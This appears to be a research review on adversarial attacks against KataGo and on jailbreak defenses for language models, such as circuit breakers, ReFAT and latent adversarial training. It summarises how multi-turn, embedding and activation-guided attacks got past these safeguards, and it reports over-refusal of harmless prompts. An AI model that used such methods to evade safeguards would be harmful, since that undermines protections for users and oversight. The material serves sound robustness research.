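KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned by playing against itself. Its neural network proposes moves and estimates who is winning, and a search then plays out some of those moves before the program chooses one. Searching more positions makes it stronger, and with a few thousand per move it is far better than any human.

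Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to beat the Go program KataGo. The attacking program played repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could query KataGo's network on any position but had no access to the weights. After 20.4 GPU-days of training (one GPU-day is a V100 graphics chip running for a day), the attacker won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points.

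Wang and colleagues then patched this weakness with a hand-written rule that forbids KataGo to pass while passing could still affect the result. The attack lost all 1,000 games against the patched program. The patch made KataGo slightly weaker, and the patched version won about 46% of games against the original.

Running the same attack method again on the patched program exposed a much more serious weakness. The new attacking program lets KataGo build a large group that loops around a smaller group of the attacker's stones, then captures the whole loop. The attacker won all 1,048 games when patched KataGo played without search, and 95.7% when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move. Unpatched KataGo lost 97.3% of its games with the same amount of search, and still lost 72% of 50 games when it searched 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

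This is displacement, but the unpatched program already had the second weakness. The cyclic attack took 2,223 GPU-days to train, about a hundred times as many as the passing attack. The patch probably doesn't account for all of that increase, because the passing attack worked only when the program used little or no search.

The attack does not require strong play, since amateurs easily beat the attacking program. A Go expert who co-wrote the paper studied the program's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without a computer's help. The expert also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. KataGo's estimate of its own winning chances typically stayed above 99% for most of a losing game and collapsed only about a move before the capture.

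David Wu, KataGo's developer, offered a partial explanation in a March 2026 interview with Go Magic, *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. An eye is an empty point enclosed by a group, and a group with two real eyes can't be captured. Players judge whether an eye is real by looking at the four points diagonal to it. If the opponent holds two or more, the eye is usually false. This rule can fail for a group that forms a loop. Wu thinks such groups are so rare in self-play that the network applies habits it learned from ordinary groups to cases where those habits are wrong.

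Wang and colleagues also compared the network's activations on two positions that differ by a single stone, one with a complete loop and one with the loop broken. The activations were fairly similar at layer 25, but a few channels (components of the activations) differed sharply at layer 26. A version of KataGo trained on cyclic positions showed a similar change in those channels while the loop was still intact. So the training probably altered the internal feature that the attack relied on, although one pair of positions is thin evidence. What happened next is therefore fair, if indirect, evidence of what follows when a feature is hardened.

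### What each repair bought

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. By May 2023, the original attacking program lost all 50 games against a version of KataGo that searched only 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker for another 1,155 GPU-days against the newer networks. The retrained attacker won 47% of 400 games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, and 7 of 40 games when it searched 100,000.

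*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) builds on that work and tests three defenses: continuing KataGo's own training on cyclic positions, repeating rounds of attack and defense, and using a different kind of network. The table gives each defense's results against newly trained attackers. The compute figures are cumulative, so the defender's total includes learning to play Go, and the attacker's includes training any earlier attacker it started from.

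| Program under attack | Defender's GPU-days | Type of attack | Attacker's GPU-days | Positions KataGo searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022, no defense | 21,681 | Cyclic | 2,223 | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 25,888 | Cyclic | 3,378 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 33,482 | Cyclic | 4,476 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 33,482 | Gift | 1,865 | 512 | 91% |
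| KataGo, May 2024 | 41,511 | Cyclic | 3,671 | 4,096 | 75% |
| After nine rounds of training | 28,296 | Cyclic, continued from the rounds | 7,337 | 4,096 | 59% |
| After nine rounds of training | 28,296 | Cyclic, trained separately | 1,401 | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | 563 | Cyclic | 2,632 | 65,536 | 78% |

The repairs to KataGo did not steadily increase the compute needed for each new attack. Adapting the May 2023 attacker to the December 2023 network took 1,098 GPU-days, while adapting it to the May 2024 network took only 293 (both figures come from subtracting running totals). By May 2024, the developer had added positions from the newest attacks to the training data, yet the attack on that network also had the higher win rate. Tseng and colleagues trained the two attackers on different schedules, so the drop in compute doesn't mean that KataGo's extra training helped the attacker,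 but there is no sign here that the weakness was close to being fixed.

Increasing the defender's search to 65,536 positions per move lowered the win rate of the attack on the December 2023 network from 65% to 27%, and that of the attack on the May 2024 network from 75% to 56%.

The attacker's advantage was that it moved last, and comparing the two sides' total compute makes the attacker look more efficient than it was. KataGo's training between December 2023 and May 2024 used about 8,000 GPU-days, but games that started from special positions made up only a few tenths of a percent of its self-play. The repair itself may have taken a few tens of GPU-days, less than the 293 that the attacker needed to get around it. Tseng and colleagues likewise conclude that defending against any fixed attack takes little compute relative to the attack.

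### Nine rounds in a row

Tseng and colleagues automated the cycle of attack and repair to see whether the attacks would eventually run out. In each of nine rounds, they trained KataGo against the latest attacking program, which was its opponent in 18% of its training games, and then trained the attacker against the new KataGo. Finding the attacks took 18 times as much compute as defending against them.

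Each new version of KataGo quickly learned to beat the attacker it had trained against in more than 95% of games, though rarely in all of them, when it searched 256 positions per move. It also beat the earlier attackers, whereas a defender that retrains only on the last attack can become vulnerable to older ones again. Tseng and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which still contained games from all the previous rounds.

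Attacks still worked after the nine rounds of training. The last attacker won 59% of games against the final version of KataGo when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, and 42% when it searched 65,536. Tseng and colleagues also trained a new attacker, which had played no part in the nine rounds, using about 5% of the defender's compute. It won 81% of games at 512 positions per move but only 4% at 4,096. Against the original KataGo, an attack that worked at low search had soon worked at high search too, so the nine rounds did give some protection. They also weakened KataGo's ordinary play, and the original, undefended version beat the final one in 66% of games.

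An attacker can do poorly against a program that is still vulnerable. In rounds five, six and eight, the attacker did relatively poorly against the version of KataGo it was training against. Researchers who stopped after one of those rounds might have concluded that KataGo was robust. But the final attacker, which trained for longer, beat all of these versions, even when they searched deeply. Tseng and colleagues think the earlier attackers had got stuck in training.

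### Different networks and later results

KataGo's networks were convolutional, so each layer combined information mainly from neighboring points. Wu had suggested that this could cause the cyclic weakness, because the network might learn a local test of a group's safety that fails on large loops. Tseng and colleagues tested this by training a program from scratch with a vision transformer, which can relate any point on the board to any other. The original attacker won 2.5% of games against it when the program searched 512 positions per move, without having trained against it. After another 409 GPU-days of training, the attacker won 78% even when the program searched 65,536 positions per move. So convolution is not the cause, or at least not the only one.

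Ju, Wu and colleagues report a more encouraging result in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, a 2025 conference paper, for a network that mixes the two designs. Compared with a purely convolutional network of the same depth, it cut what they call the attack probability from 70.44% to 23.91%. But they tested it against a static attack, using 24 existing games by the original attacking program, and KataGo's own repairs looked even better on tests of that kind. KataGo has since released transformer networks, and the analysis service AI Sensei says in *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* that they misread complicated fights less often.

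In the 2026 interview, Wu said that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the cyclic positions it used to get wrong. He still considers the problem unsolved because loops vary in size, the number and size of their eyes, how many empty points border each group and how they interact with other groups, and some combination will always be missing from the training data. According to *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式*, a Chinese news report (凤凰网, 2026), former world champion Ke Jie said in an August 2026 livestream that people can now beat the top programs by playing in a deliberately chaotic way, even after giving the programs a nine-stone handicap. The report includes no game records or program versions, and the earlier experiment by Wang and colleagues also used a nine-stone handicap, so Ke may have been describing the known weakness rather than a new round of attacks.

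### New weaknesses or variants of the old one

Nearly all the successful attacks after the first repair used loops, which differed in size, position and the stones inside them. These differences hardly matter to a person, who can beat the standard versions the same way, by capturing the inner group before the loop is captured. KataGo learned to handle the loops it had trained on but did not learn that general reply.

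The exception is the gift attack on the December 2023 network, in which KataGo gives up two stones in a position where it would normally recapture one. Go forbids a move that recreates an earlier position of the whole board, and the attacker has arranged for the recapture to do so. This rule almost never matters in this shape, and KataGo's network misses it. The mistake takes only a few moves to play out, so search corrects it more easily than it corrects a misjudged loop.

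The attackers found both variants and new weaknesses partly because of where they started. Most began as copies of an earlier cyclic attacker, so they predictably found more loops. Tseng and colleagues started two from an early version that had not yet discovered the cyclic attack. One developed the gift attack, while the other, the fresh attacker in the nine-round experiment, still found a loop. Two runs are too few to estimate how many other weaknesses remain, but cyclic groups were evidently still easy to find after nine rounds of repairs aimed at them.

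Each repair seems to have blocked only some of a group of related attacks. Majumdar and Chavan's model predicts fast progress when fixing one attack also fixes related ones, but in Go one fix seldom did so. These results don't count as relocation in the strict sense, because neither team tracked where the feature moved inside the network after each repair.

### What carries over to language models

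The lesson about testing applies most directly to chat models. A defense's success against the fixed attack it was trained on was almost no guide to how it would do against the next one. In KataGo's case, the fixed attack's win rate fell to zero, but a retrained attacker then won about half the games or more. Testing a hardened chat model with a refusal direction computed before the hardening has the same weakness. A failed gradient-guided search for jailbreak text is also weak evidence of robustness, because the defense may have hidden the gradient or the search may have got stuck, as it did in three of the nine Go rounds.

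Tseng and colleagues make a stronger argument. Go should be an easy place to build a robust system, because the programs are far better than people, an attacker has only a limited set of legal moves, and the game itself requires playing well against a hostile opponent. If robustness fails there, it should be harder to achieve in open-ended settings. This is reasonable, but a chat model has an option that a Go program lacks. It can refuse a suspicious request, though this annoys some users, whereas KataGo has to keep playing and can lose the game through one large blunder.

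Access also differs. The Go attackers could play unlimited games against a frozen copy. Attackers have the same freedom with published weights, and estimating a refusal direction takes far less than thousands of GPU-days. A company that hosts its model can limit attempts and, given how easy repairs were in Go, patch each attack soon after discovering it. Tseng and colleagues similarly suggest a defense that updates while the attacker is still learning.

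The most important difference is whether the model already represents the feature it needs. Tseng and colleagues attribute KataGo's failure to never having learned to represent cyclic groups properly, so training on examples of some loops did not teach it about the rest. Chat models already separate harmful requests from harmless ones clearly enough that a difference of averages can find the gap. Training a chat model to refuse without the refusal direction therefore means teaching it to make better use of something it already represents, which may well be easier than teaching KataGo a concept it lacked. The Go experiments can't settle whether it is easier, because neither team trained directly against the channels at layer 26.

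## One defense followed through successive attacks: circuit breakers

Developers who use circuit breakers train a model directly on its own activations, which neither Go team tried. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) presented the method in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* as a way out of the cycle of attack and repair. Gray Swan AI, the company where several of them worked, released the code and the hardened models in July 2024. Other researchers began finding ways around the defense within days, and their re-tests show which parts of the original claim have held up.

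### How representation rerouting works

Representation rerouting, the main version of the method, needs two sets of text. The circuit breaker set contains harmful requests and answers written by an uncensored language model. Zou and colleagues removed any that closely resembled the HarmBench requests they planned to test on. For a model that already refuses, such as Llama-3, they also found it useful to keep only the answers, because the requests may trigger refusal and the training needs the activations that arise once an attacker has got past it.

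The retain set contains text that the model should process as before. It includes ordinary instructional conversations, harmless XSTest prompts that look dangerous and, for Llama-3, examples of proper refusals.

During training, a frozen copy of the original model reads the same text as the model being trained. On text from the circuit breaker set, the loss compares the direction of their activations, h_old and h_new:

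$$L_{\text{reroute}} = \text{ReLU}\big(\cos(h_{\text{old}},\,h_{\text{new}})\big)$$

The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose h_old is (3, 4). At the start h_new is the same, so the loss is 1. If training turns h_new to (4, 3), the loss is 24/25, or 0.96. At (4, −3) the vectors are at right angles and the loss is 0. Turning h_new further makes the cosine negative, but the ReLU keeps the loss at 0.

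On text from the retain set, the loss is the distance between the two activations, so any change counts against the model:

$$L_{\text{retain}} = \lVert h_{\text{old}} - h_{\text{new}} \rVert$$

Training minimizes a weighted sum of the two losses, and the weights change as it proceeds. At step t of T, the rerouting loss has weight α(1 − t/2T) and the retain loss has weight αt/2T. For Llama-3, α was 10 and T was 150, so the weights were 10 and 0 at the start, 7.5 and 2.5 halfway through, and 5 and 5 at the end. Early training therefore mainly reroutes harmful activations, with little penalty for disrupting others, and later training puts more weight on restoring those others. Training took 20 minutes on one A100 GPU.

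Zou and colleagues applied the losses at layers 10 and 20. The later layers had learned to process activations that point in the original directions, so when a harmful answer begins and the activations point elsewhere, the text usually becomes gibberish. In one test, the researchers supplied the opening words of a harmful answer, and the activations from layer 10 onward changed direction sharply before the model had produced a word of its own.

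Neither loss says anything about text that resembles neither set. What happens to its activations depends on how the training generalizes.

### Why the attack was not supposed to matter

Adversarial training teaches a model to resist the attacks it has seen, and attackers then look for others. Zou and colleagues argue that circuit breakers avoid this because the representation behind a harmful output is independent of the attack that elicits it. If so, a defender needs examples of harmful outputs, which are easier to cover than all the prompts that might produce them. In the terms of Majumdar and Chavan's model, one repair would block a very large family of attacks.

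The argument assumes that the training examples produce the same activations that real attacks will produce later, and that those activations depend mainly on the harmful text itself rather than on what came before it. The second assumption is questionable because each layer computes a token's activation partly from the tokens before it, so the same sentence can have different activations in different conversations.

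The original paper already included an experiment relevant to the first premise. Zou and colleagues split the circuit breaker set into six categories of harm and trained a separate model on each. Every model resisted requests in its own category well. Protection in other categories depended largely on how similar they were to the training data, and training on broad categories such as illegal activities carried over better than training on narrow ones such as cybercrime.

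### The first results

The original tests covered ten conditions, including plain requests with no attack. The table gives attack success rates on HarmBench, in percent, for six of them and the average of all ten. The adversarially trained Mistral, an earlier defense, was trained against the nonsense-suffix attack in the second row.

| Attack | Llama-3 8B, original | Llama-3 8B, rerouted | Mistral 7B, original | Mistral 7B, adversarially trained | Mistral 7B, rerouted |
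|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.4 | 1.2 | 57.8 | 16.5 | 4.9 |
| Nonsense suffix | 44.5 | 2.5 | 88.7 | 7.8 | 11.2 |
| Prompts rewritten by another model | 18.7 | 7.5 | 69.5 | 59.9 | 23.3 |
| Opening words supplied by the attacker | 84.9 | 3.3 | 95.0 | 46.9 | 4.9 |
| Activations steered away from refusal | 91.2 | 8.7 | 73.7 | 30.7 | 6.2 |
| Input embeddings | 80.4 | 9.6 | 92.1 | 46.3 | 15.7 |
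| Average of all ten | 38.1 | 3.8 | 76.7 | 31.7 | 9.8 |

The Mistral columns are the best evidence for the argument. Adversarial training beat rerouting on the attack it had trained against, 7.8% to 11.2%, but did much worse on most of the others. Rerouting protected more evenly, although nobody had trained it on any of these attacks. (The researchers did use fixed attack prompts from a separate part of HarmBench to choose the training settings.)

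The steering attack most resembles ablating the refusal direction. Zou and colleagues computed the directions from the activations of the model under attack, so they did not test a hardened model with an outdated direction. But they used one fixed choice of layers and strength for each model, while an attacker with the weights could try many combinations.

The embedding attack bypasses text and searches directly over the lists of numbers that the model's first layer receives, which need not correspond to real tokens. Only someone running the model can do this. Zou and colleagues called the threat model unrealistically strong but used it as a stand-in for the worst case, so the 9.6% was among their most impressive figures.

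The method also seemed to have little effect on general performance. Llama-3's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation and instruction following, fell from 8.05 to 8.00. In a model that accepts images, rerouting cut compliance under attack by altered pictures from 91.0% to 14.3%. When the researchers forced a model to begin its reply with a call to a software tool, rerouting cut compliance with harmful requests from 82% to 14%. Cygnet, a version of Llama-3 that combines circuit breakers with other controls on its activations, had a compliance rate of zero in every condition except the embedding attack, where the rate was 7.9%.

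### Better searches with the same kind of access

The first re-test, *Breaking Circuit Breakers* (Thompson and Sklar, 2024), was written for the research group Confirm Labs and appeared on July 15, 2024. Thompson and Sklar noticed that the search attacks in the original tests all looked for a prompt that made a stock compliant opening to the model's reply more likely. When Thompson and Sklar aimed for a different opening, the defense failed, and they called this a moderate vulnerability.

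The evidence for that was thin. A critic in the discussion of *Breaking Circuit Breakers* objected that the post chose its opening on one example and then evaluated it on the same one. The critic would count it as a very strong result for the defense if an attacker needed four times as many runs per success and succeeded only inconsistently. One of the post's authors replied that the successful opening was only the fourth one tried. Another reader argued that a single case can be informative when the question is worst-case performance. Both the critic and this reader can be right, since one success shows that the defense didn't fully block the attack but doesn't measure how much harder the attack has become.

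Their other attack was more damaging. It still produced an ordinary text prompt, but it guided the search with the model's internal activations instead of a target opening. Thompson and Sklar reported that it easily broke the hardened model, even when the prompt also had to read as fluent text.

A week later, Schwinn and Geisler returned to the embedding attack. An attacker who can change the embeddings without limit should nearly always succeed, so the earlier success rate of 9.6% was a reason to suspect that the search was weak. With a better-tuned version of the same attack, they reached 100%. They call this threat model unrealistic for proprietary models, whose users can send only text. It is realistic for models with published weights, but anyone who has the weights can also fine-tune the safeguards away. The result matters more as evidence that the model could still produce harmful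 outputs, an ability Zou and colleagues had said they aimed to remove.

Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) later found a similar problem with text attacks. In *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, they point out that a model can begin with a compliant phrase and then continue harmlessly. A search that scores only the opening can therefore settle on prompts that lead to gibberish, particularly against circuit breakers, which are meant to interrupt an answer that has already started. When they scored the harmfulness of whole replies instead, success against the circuit-breaker model rose from 2% to 50%, though the test used a subset of requests and the replies often stuttered. The new objective also roughly doubled the success rate on ordinary Llama-3, so some of the increase comes from the attack being stronger in general.

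Attacks not adapted to the defense did much worse. *AmpleGCG-Plus* (2024) describes a program, trained against the original Llama-2 7B, that generates nonsense suffixes. Against a version with circuit breakers, it failed on all 100 requests in one set and succeeded on 10 of 520 in another. The paper suggests that the successful suffixes may have produced activations unlike any in the circuit breaker set, but it did not measure them.

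There is also some evidence that circuit breakers force attackers to make more tries. Hughes, who worked on an attack that submits many variations of a request, compared how success grows with the number of tries. A defense that only shifts this curve multiplies the number of tries needed by a constant, while one that changes the slope can make the multiple grow as the attacker aims for higher success. Hughes found that circuit breakers changed the slope "a bit", whereas adversarial training against a different attack had left it unchanged in earlier work.

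### Harmless requests

The original paper tested for over-refusal on 500 harmless requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. With circuit breakers, Llama-3's refusal rate rose from 2.2% to 6.2%, well below the 20.6% of Claude 3 Opus, a commercial model. Thompson and Sklar found a rise from 4% to 38.5% on OR-Bench, whose harmless prompts are written to look dangerous.

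Both figures appear correct. One of the post's authors also tested 200 WildChat requests and got numbers similar to the original ones. Most WildChat requests are far from the line between acceptable and unacceptable, while OR-Bench concentrates on requests near it. XSTest would have been a poor substitute because its prompts were part of the retain set.

The same author suspected that the hardened model had started reacting more to alarming words than to the request as a whole. For example, it refused to help someone with COVID get treatment "without breaking the law". Another participant in the discussion replied that this couldn't be the whole explanation, because the model also rejected harmful requests without such words, including requests in French. A third wondered whether refusing oddly suspicious requests was a flaw at all.

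Either way, this complicates comparisons between rounds, because some of the drop from 38.1% to 3.8% may come from a stricter standard for what the model refuses rather than better resistance to attacks. The post's author made this point and still called circuit breakers "a major step forward in adversarial defense".

### Attacks over several turns

The attacks described so far each fit into one message. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) let experienced human testers attack through a conversation. Up to three testers worked independently on each of 240 HarmBench requests, and each tester had at most 30 minutes per request. An attack counted as successful only if human reviewers and a judging model agreed that it had worked.

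The testers succeeded on 51.7% of the requests against Llama-3 with representation rerouting, the lowest rate among the four defenses in the study. Six automated single-message attacks combined succeeded on 8.3%. A successful human attack took 13.9 minutes on average.

The extra turns may not explain the whole gap, because people may be better attackers than the six programs. Li and colleagues advise caution in comparing the two rates. Still, about 92% of the successful HarmBench attacks across the four defenses took more than one turn. A larger limitation is that the testers did not attack the original Llama-3, so the study can't show how much the defense slowed them down or reduced their success.

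Their comments fit the OR-Bench result. Several said the model broke into gibberish at particular words, which made rewording effective. One complained that even a question about what doctors do could end in gibberish once the answer mentioned disease. A gibberish reply usually made the rest of the conversation unusable, so the tester had to start again or go back to an earlier point.

Cygnet did worse than plain rerouting in this test, although it had done better in the automated ones. The testers succeeded on 70.4% of requests, compared with zero for every text attack in the original paper. Li and colleagues warn that the system prompts may have differed. The 70.4% includes only successes before Cygnet's circuit breaker tripped, because tripping it ends the conversation on the company's chat site. The total rose to 77.5% through the programming interface, where users could continue after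 a trip.

Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) made the missing comparison with the original model in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*. They automated Crescendo, an attack that moves toward a harmful goal through messages that each look harmless, and ran it 20 times for each of ten goals. It succeeded in 54.2% of attempts against the circuit-breaker model and 64.2% against the original model. Circuit breakers therefore prevented about a sixth of the successes, compared with about nine tenths in the defense's original tests.

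Even that sixth is uncertain, because with 200 runs per model, the margin of error on the ten-point difference is almost ten points. The effect also varied widely between goals. For one weapon-making request, success fell from 55.6% to 7.1%, while for another it rose from 52.9% to 62.5%. Some runs were evidently left out of the count, since 20 runs can't produce a rate such as 55.6%.

### Why the circuit breakers did not trip

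To study the model's internals, Bullwinkel and colleagues trained a probe to tell from a single token's activation which of the method's own two datasets the token came from. They used 2,400 pairs of requests and answers from each dataset. The probe was right 99.9% of the time on held-out tokens from the hardened model. That figure may be slightly too high, because a random split of tokens can put parts of the same answer in both the training and test sets.

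They then took the final, harmful answers from five successful multi-turn attacks and changed the preceding conversation without changing the answers. When the model's context contained only the last exchange, the probe generally classified more of the answer's tokens as harmful. Adding the exchange before it usually reduced that share sharply. With the full conversation in context, the answers lay closer to the benign examples than to the harmful ones. Replacing the conversation with a blunt request for the same thing consistently raised the share of tokens classified as harmful again.

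The activations behind a harmful answer therefore depended on how the attacker elicited it, contrary to the second premise of the original argument. The rerouting loss had changed activations in one region of activation space, while the retain loss had trained the model to preserve those in another. The activations for multi-turn answers fell mostly in the preserved region.

The attack didn't depend on the number of turns. When Bullwinkel and colleagues put the whole conversation into a single message, the probe's readings were nearly identical and the attack generally still worked. This isn't a practical shortcut, because the attacker would also have to write the model's replies. Hiding the model's earlier replies made the answer look more harmful in some conversations but had little effect in others.

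This explanation rests on five conversations, one kind of attack and two versions of one model. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may respond to some difference other than harm, possibly the length of the preceding text. All five attacks succeeded, so the probe's readings could not be compared with readings from conversations in which the defense worked. One of the five conversations, about firearms, lacked the usual sharp drop, perhaps because the circuit breaker set contained little like it.

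### Displacement or a weak first test

The re-tests exposed two kinds of failure. Schwinn and Geisler attacked the same model with the same access as the original embedding attack and changed the same part of the input, so the rise from 9.6% to 100% means that the first search was too weak. The rise from 2% to 50% has the same explanation, because the attack still used a single text prompt and only its objective had improved. In both cases, the defense had left the original route of attack open, as obfuscated gradients did in image classifiers.

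The multi-turn results are much better evidence of displacement. The hardened model resisted many single-message attacks that worked on the original, but multi-turn attacks succeeded almost as often as before, and the probe points to a plausible internal reason. Circuit breakers did not create this weakness, since the original model had it too. In the earlier example with three routes, they made route A harder to use while route B stayed about as easy as before.

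The prompts guided by internal activations are harder to classify. They might have produced harmful answers through activations that the training missed, which would be displacement, or they might have restored the original activations. Telling these possibilities apart would require measuring the activations during the attack.

If the first test was weak, a defender should run a stronger search before redesigning the defense. Displacement instead suggests that the training data is missing examples, in this case harmful answers at the end of innocent-looking conversations.

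### Replies and later versions

The original paper limits its claim to single-turn conversations, so the multi-turn results don't contradict it, but they do weaken the argument behind it. In an online exchange with a critic, one of the paper's authors said the team had found a jailbreak by hand after about a week of trying. The author added that the team had never claimed to have eliminated jailbreaks, only to have made them harder to find.

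The same critic had predicted that an ordinary probe would do as well as circuit breakers. Zou and colleagues ran the comparison and added it to the paper. They set the probes to refuse as many WildChat requests as the rerouted Llama-3 did. Over five conditions, attacks succeeded 9.0% of the time against a linear probe, 6.8% against a small neural network probe and 3.1% against rerouting. The critic conceded the point. But the attacks were not designed to evade the probes, so the comparison doesn't show how the three defenses would rank against an adaptive attacker.

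*X-Boundary* (2025) tries to fix both the multi-turn weakness and the over-refusal. It argues that models trained with earlier methods don't learn an exact boundary between harmful and harmless activations, so they treat harmless activations near harmful ones as harmful. The new method adds an explicit training objective to separate the two. *X-Boundary* reports the lowest over-refusal rate among the methods it compares and state-of-the-art resistance to multi-turn attacks. Like the 3.8% figure from 2024, these results come from the defense's own developers.

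## Developers' own tests of defenses built on the refusal direction

Unlike circuit breakers, some defenses are built on the refusal direction. Most train the model to refuse even with that direction removed, while two newer ones are meant to let the attacker remove something but gain nothing from it. Each defense was first tested by its developers, and the results depend heavily on whether the attacker in the test computed the direction on the original model or on the hardened one.

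### One feature behind many jailbreaks

Adversarial training on text is slow because every training example needs its own search for a jailbreak. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, propose a faster method called ReFAT. They argue that even jailbreaks that look nothing alike suppress the same refusal feature inside the model. If so, a developer can skip the search and remove the feature during training instead.

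They tested this idea on Llama-3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B with four attacks: nonsense suffixes, requests rewritten by another model, prompts evolved by a genetic algorithm, and a fixed set of handwritten templates. For the prompts that worked, they averaged the shift in activations from the plain request to the attack prompt. In all three models, the average shift pointed roughly opposite to the refusal feature, and it matched that opposite direction far more closely than it matched a random one.

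Yu and colleagues also reversed the shift, because a similar direction doesn't prove that the shift causes the jailbreak. In the two-dimensional example from the start of the report, harmful requests average 6.4 along the refusal direction and harmless ones 1.4. If an attack pushed a harmful request down to 1.4, reversing the shift would mean setting that component back to 6.4 and leaving everything else as the attack had made it. When they reversed the shift in this way, nearly all the jailbreaks failed.

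A weakness of this test is that restoring the direction might produce refusals however the jailbreak had worked. Arditi and colleagues had shown that adding the direction can make a model refuse even harmless requests. Scores on MMLU and MT-Bench barely changed when the direction was restored, which is evidence that the model wasn't refusing everything, but neither benchmark contains many requests near the line between acceptable and unacceptable.

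The third argument is that removing the feature is close to the worst thing an attacker could do to the activations. Yu and colleagues compared the feature with 99 random directions of the same length and ranked them by how strongly each one moved the model from refusing to complying. Features from the last few layers ranked near the top. This is a weak test, because Llama-3 8B's activations have 4,096 dimensions. Two random directions in such a space typically have a cosine of about 1/64, so 99 draws cover very little of it. A gradient-based search would be a much stronger test.

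### What ReFAT does and how it scored

ReFAT fine-tunes the model on harmful requests paired with refusals and harmless requests paired with helpful answers. Half the time, it removes the refusal feature from the model's activations on the harmful requests, but not the harmless ones, and trains the model to refuse without it. Because the feature can change as the weights change, ReFAT recomputes it every four steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests.

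ReFAT adds little computation to ordinary fine-tuning. It needs 1.5 times as many forward passes through the model and no extra backward passes. R2D2, an earlier method that searches for new nonsense suffixes during training, needs 2,566 times as many forward passes and six times as many backward passes.

The table gives attack success rates on Llama-3 8B, in percent, averaged over three judges. Ordinary refusal training uses the same harmful requests and refusals as ReFAT but never removes the feature.

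| Attack | Original | Ordinary refusal training | Latent adversarial training | ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.4 | 4.9 | 3.3 | 7.6 |
| Nonsense suffix | 27.1 | 28.3 | 9.1 | 13.3 |
| Request rewritten by another model | 29.9 | 29.1 | 20.7 | 11.5 |
| Handwritten templates | 7.1 | 7.2 | 6.3 | 5.5 |
| Refusal feature removed | 53.3 | 50.8 | 45.0 | 10.4 |

The last row shows the main result: compliance under attack fell from 53.3% to 10.4%. The hardened model already complied with 7.6% of the requests when nobody attacked it, so removing the feature gained the attacker less than three percentage points. Ordinary refusal training made almost no difference to this attack, so the benefit comes from removing the feature during training rather than from the extra examples. Compliance under the same attack fell from 85.6% to 21.1% on Mistral and from 92.8% to 18.8% on Gemma.

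However, the paper doesn't explicitly state whether the attack recomputed the feature on the hardened model. If the attack reused the original model's feature, the low figures could also mean that the feature had moved.

The results for prompt attacks partly support the idea of a shared mechanism. ReFAT more than halved the success rate of rewritten requests without training on any. It did less well than latent adversarial training against nonsense suffixes. The suffixes that still worked, an example of displacement, often pushed the model into another language or into slang. Yu and colleagues had computed the feature from standard English instructions, and they suggest using more varied ones.

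ReFAT reduced the model's usefulness only slightly by the paper's own measures. MMLU fell from 65.9 to 65.2 and MT-Bench from 7.24 to 6.98, while compliance with harmless XSTest prompts stayed at about 97%. The training data included 150 other XSTest prompts, so the 97% figure may overstate how often the model complies with harmless prompts in general.

### Searching for the perturbation instead of naming it

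Unlike ReFAT, targeted latent adversarial training does not assume that the developer knows which feature attackers will suppress. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) start from evidence that fine-tuning tends to hide a model's harmful abilities rather than remove them. They search for changes to the activations that bring those abilities out, then train the model to behave well under those changes.

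Each training example consists of a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. Write h(x) for the activations of request x. The method alternates between two steps:

$$\delta^{*} = \underset{\lVert\delta\rVert\,\le\,\varepsilon}{\arg\min}\ \text{loss}\big(\text{harmful answer}\mid h(x)+\delta\big)$$

$$\text{then adjust the weights to reduce}\quad \text{loss}\big(\text{refusal}\mid h(x)+\delta^{*}\big)$$

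The first step uses projected gradient descent, which Mądry and colleagues ran on pixels, to find the change δ that makes the harmful answer most likely. The second step teaches the model to refuse despite that change. Earlier, untargeted versions looked only for changes that made the good answer less likely, and those versions worked much worse against some attacks. Sheshadri and colleagues perturb four layers spaced evenly through the network, each with its own limit ε, and only at the tokens of the request.

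ReFAT trains against one kind of change, removing the feature, however large that change must be, while latent adversarial training allows changes in any direction but limits their size. In the two-dimensional example, ablation moves the request at (7, 1) by 5 units, so latent adversarial training with a limit of 3 would not include that change. Ablation also acts on every token of the answer, and latent adversarial training doesn't perturb those tokens. A model could therefore do well against every perturbation used in training and still stop refusing under ablation.

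Sheshadri and colleagues tested six kinds of prompt attack, some of them searches guided by the target model's gradients, but didn't test ablation. On Llama-3 8B, the success rate of nonsense suffixes fell from 19.7% to 0.9%, and that of prefilling, where the attacker supplies the opening words of the answer, fell from 48.8% to 6.8%. The hardened model was also trained against perturbed input embeddings, so latent training can't account for all of the improvement. The judge may have overstated the remaining success rates, since the researchers estimate that in some cases most of the attacks it counted as successful were false alarms. They also bypassed the hardened model with a handwritten prompt that presented a request as a question about history.

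The model's MMLU score fell from 63.8% to 61.3%, and the model still complied with 99.8% of harmless requests written to resemble the harmful ones in style. Training took nine times as much computation as ordinary refusal training, but less than 1/700 as much as R2D2. The researchers found the method sensitive to the choice of data, layers and ε, and tested it only on models with at most 10 billion parameters.

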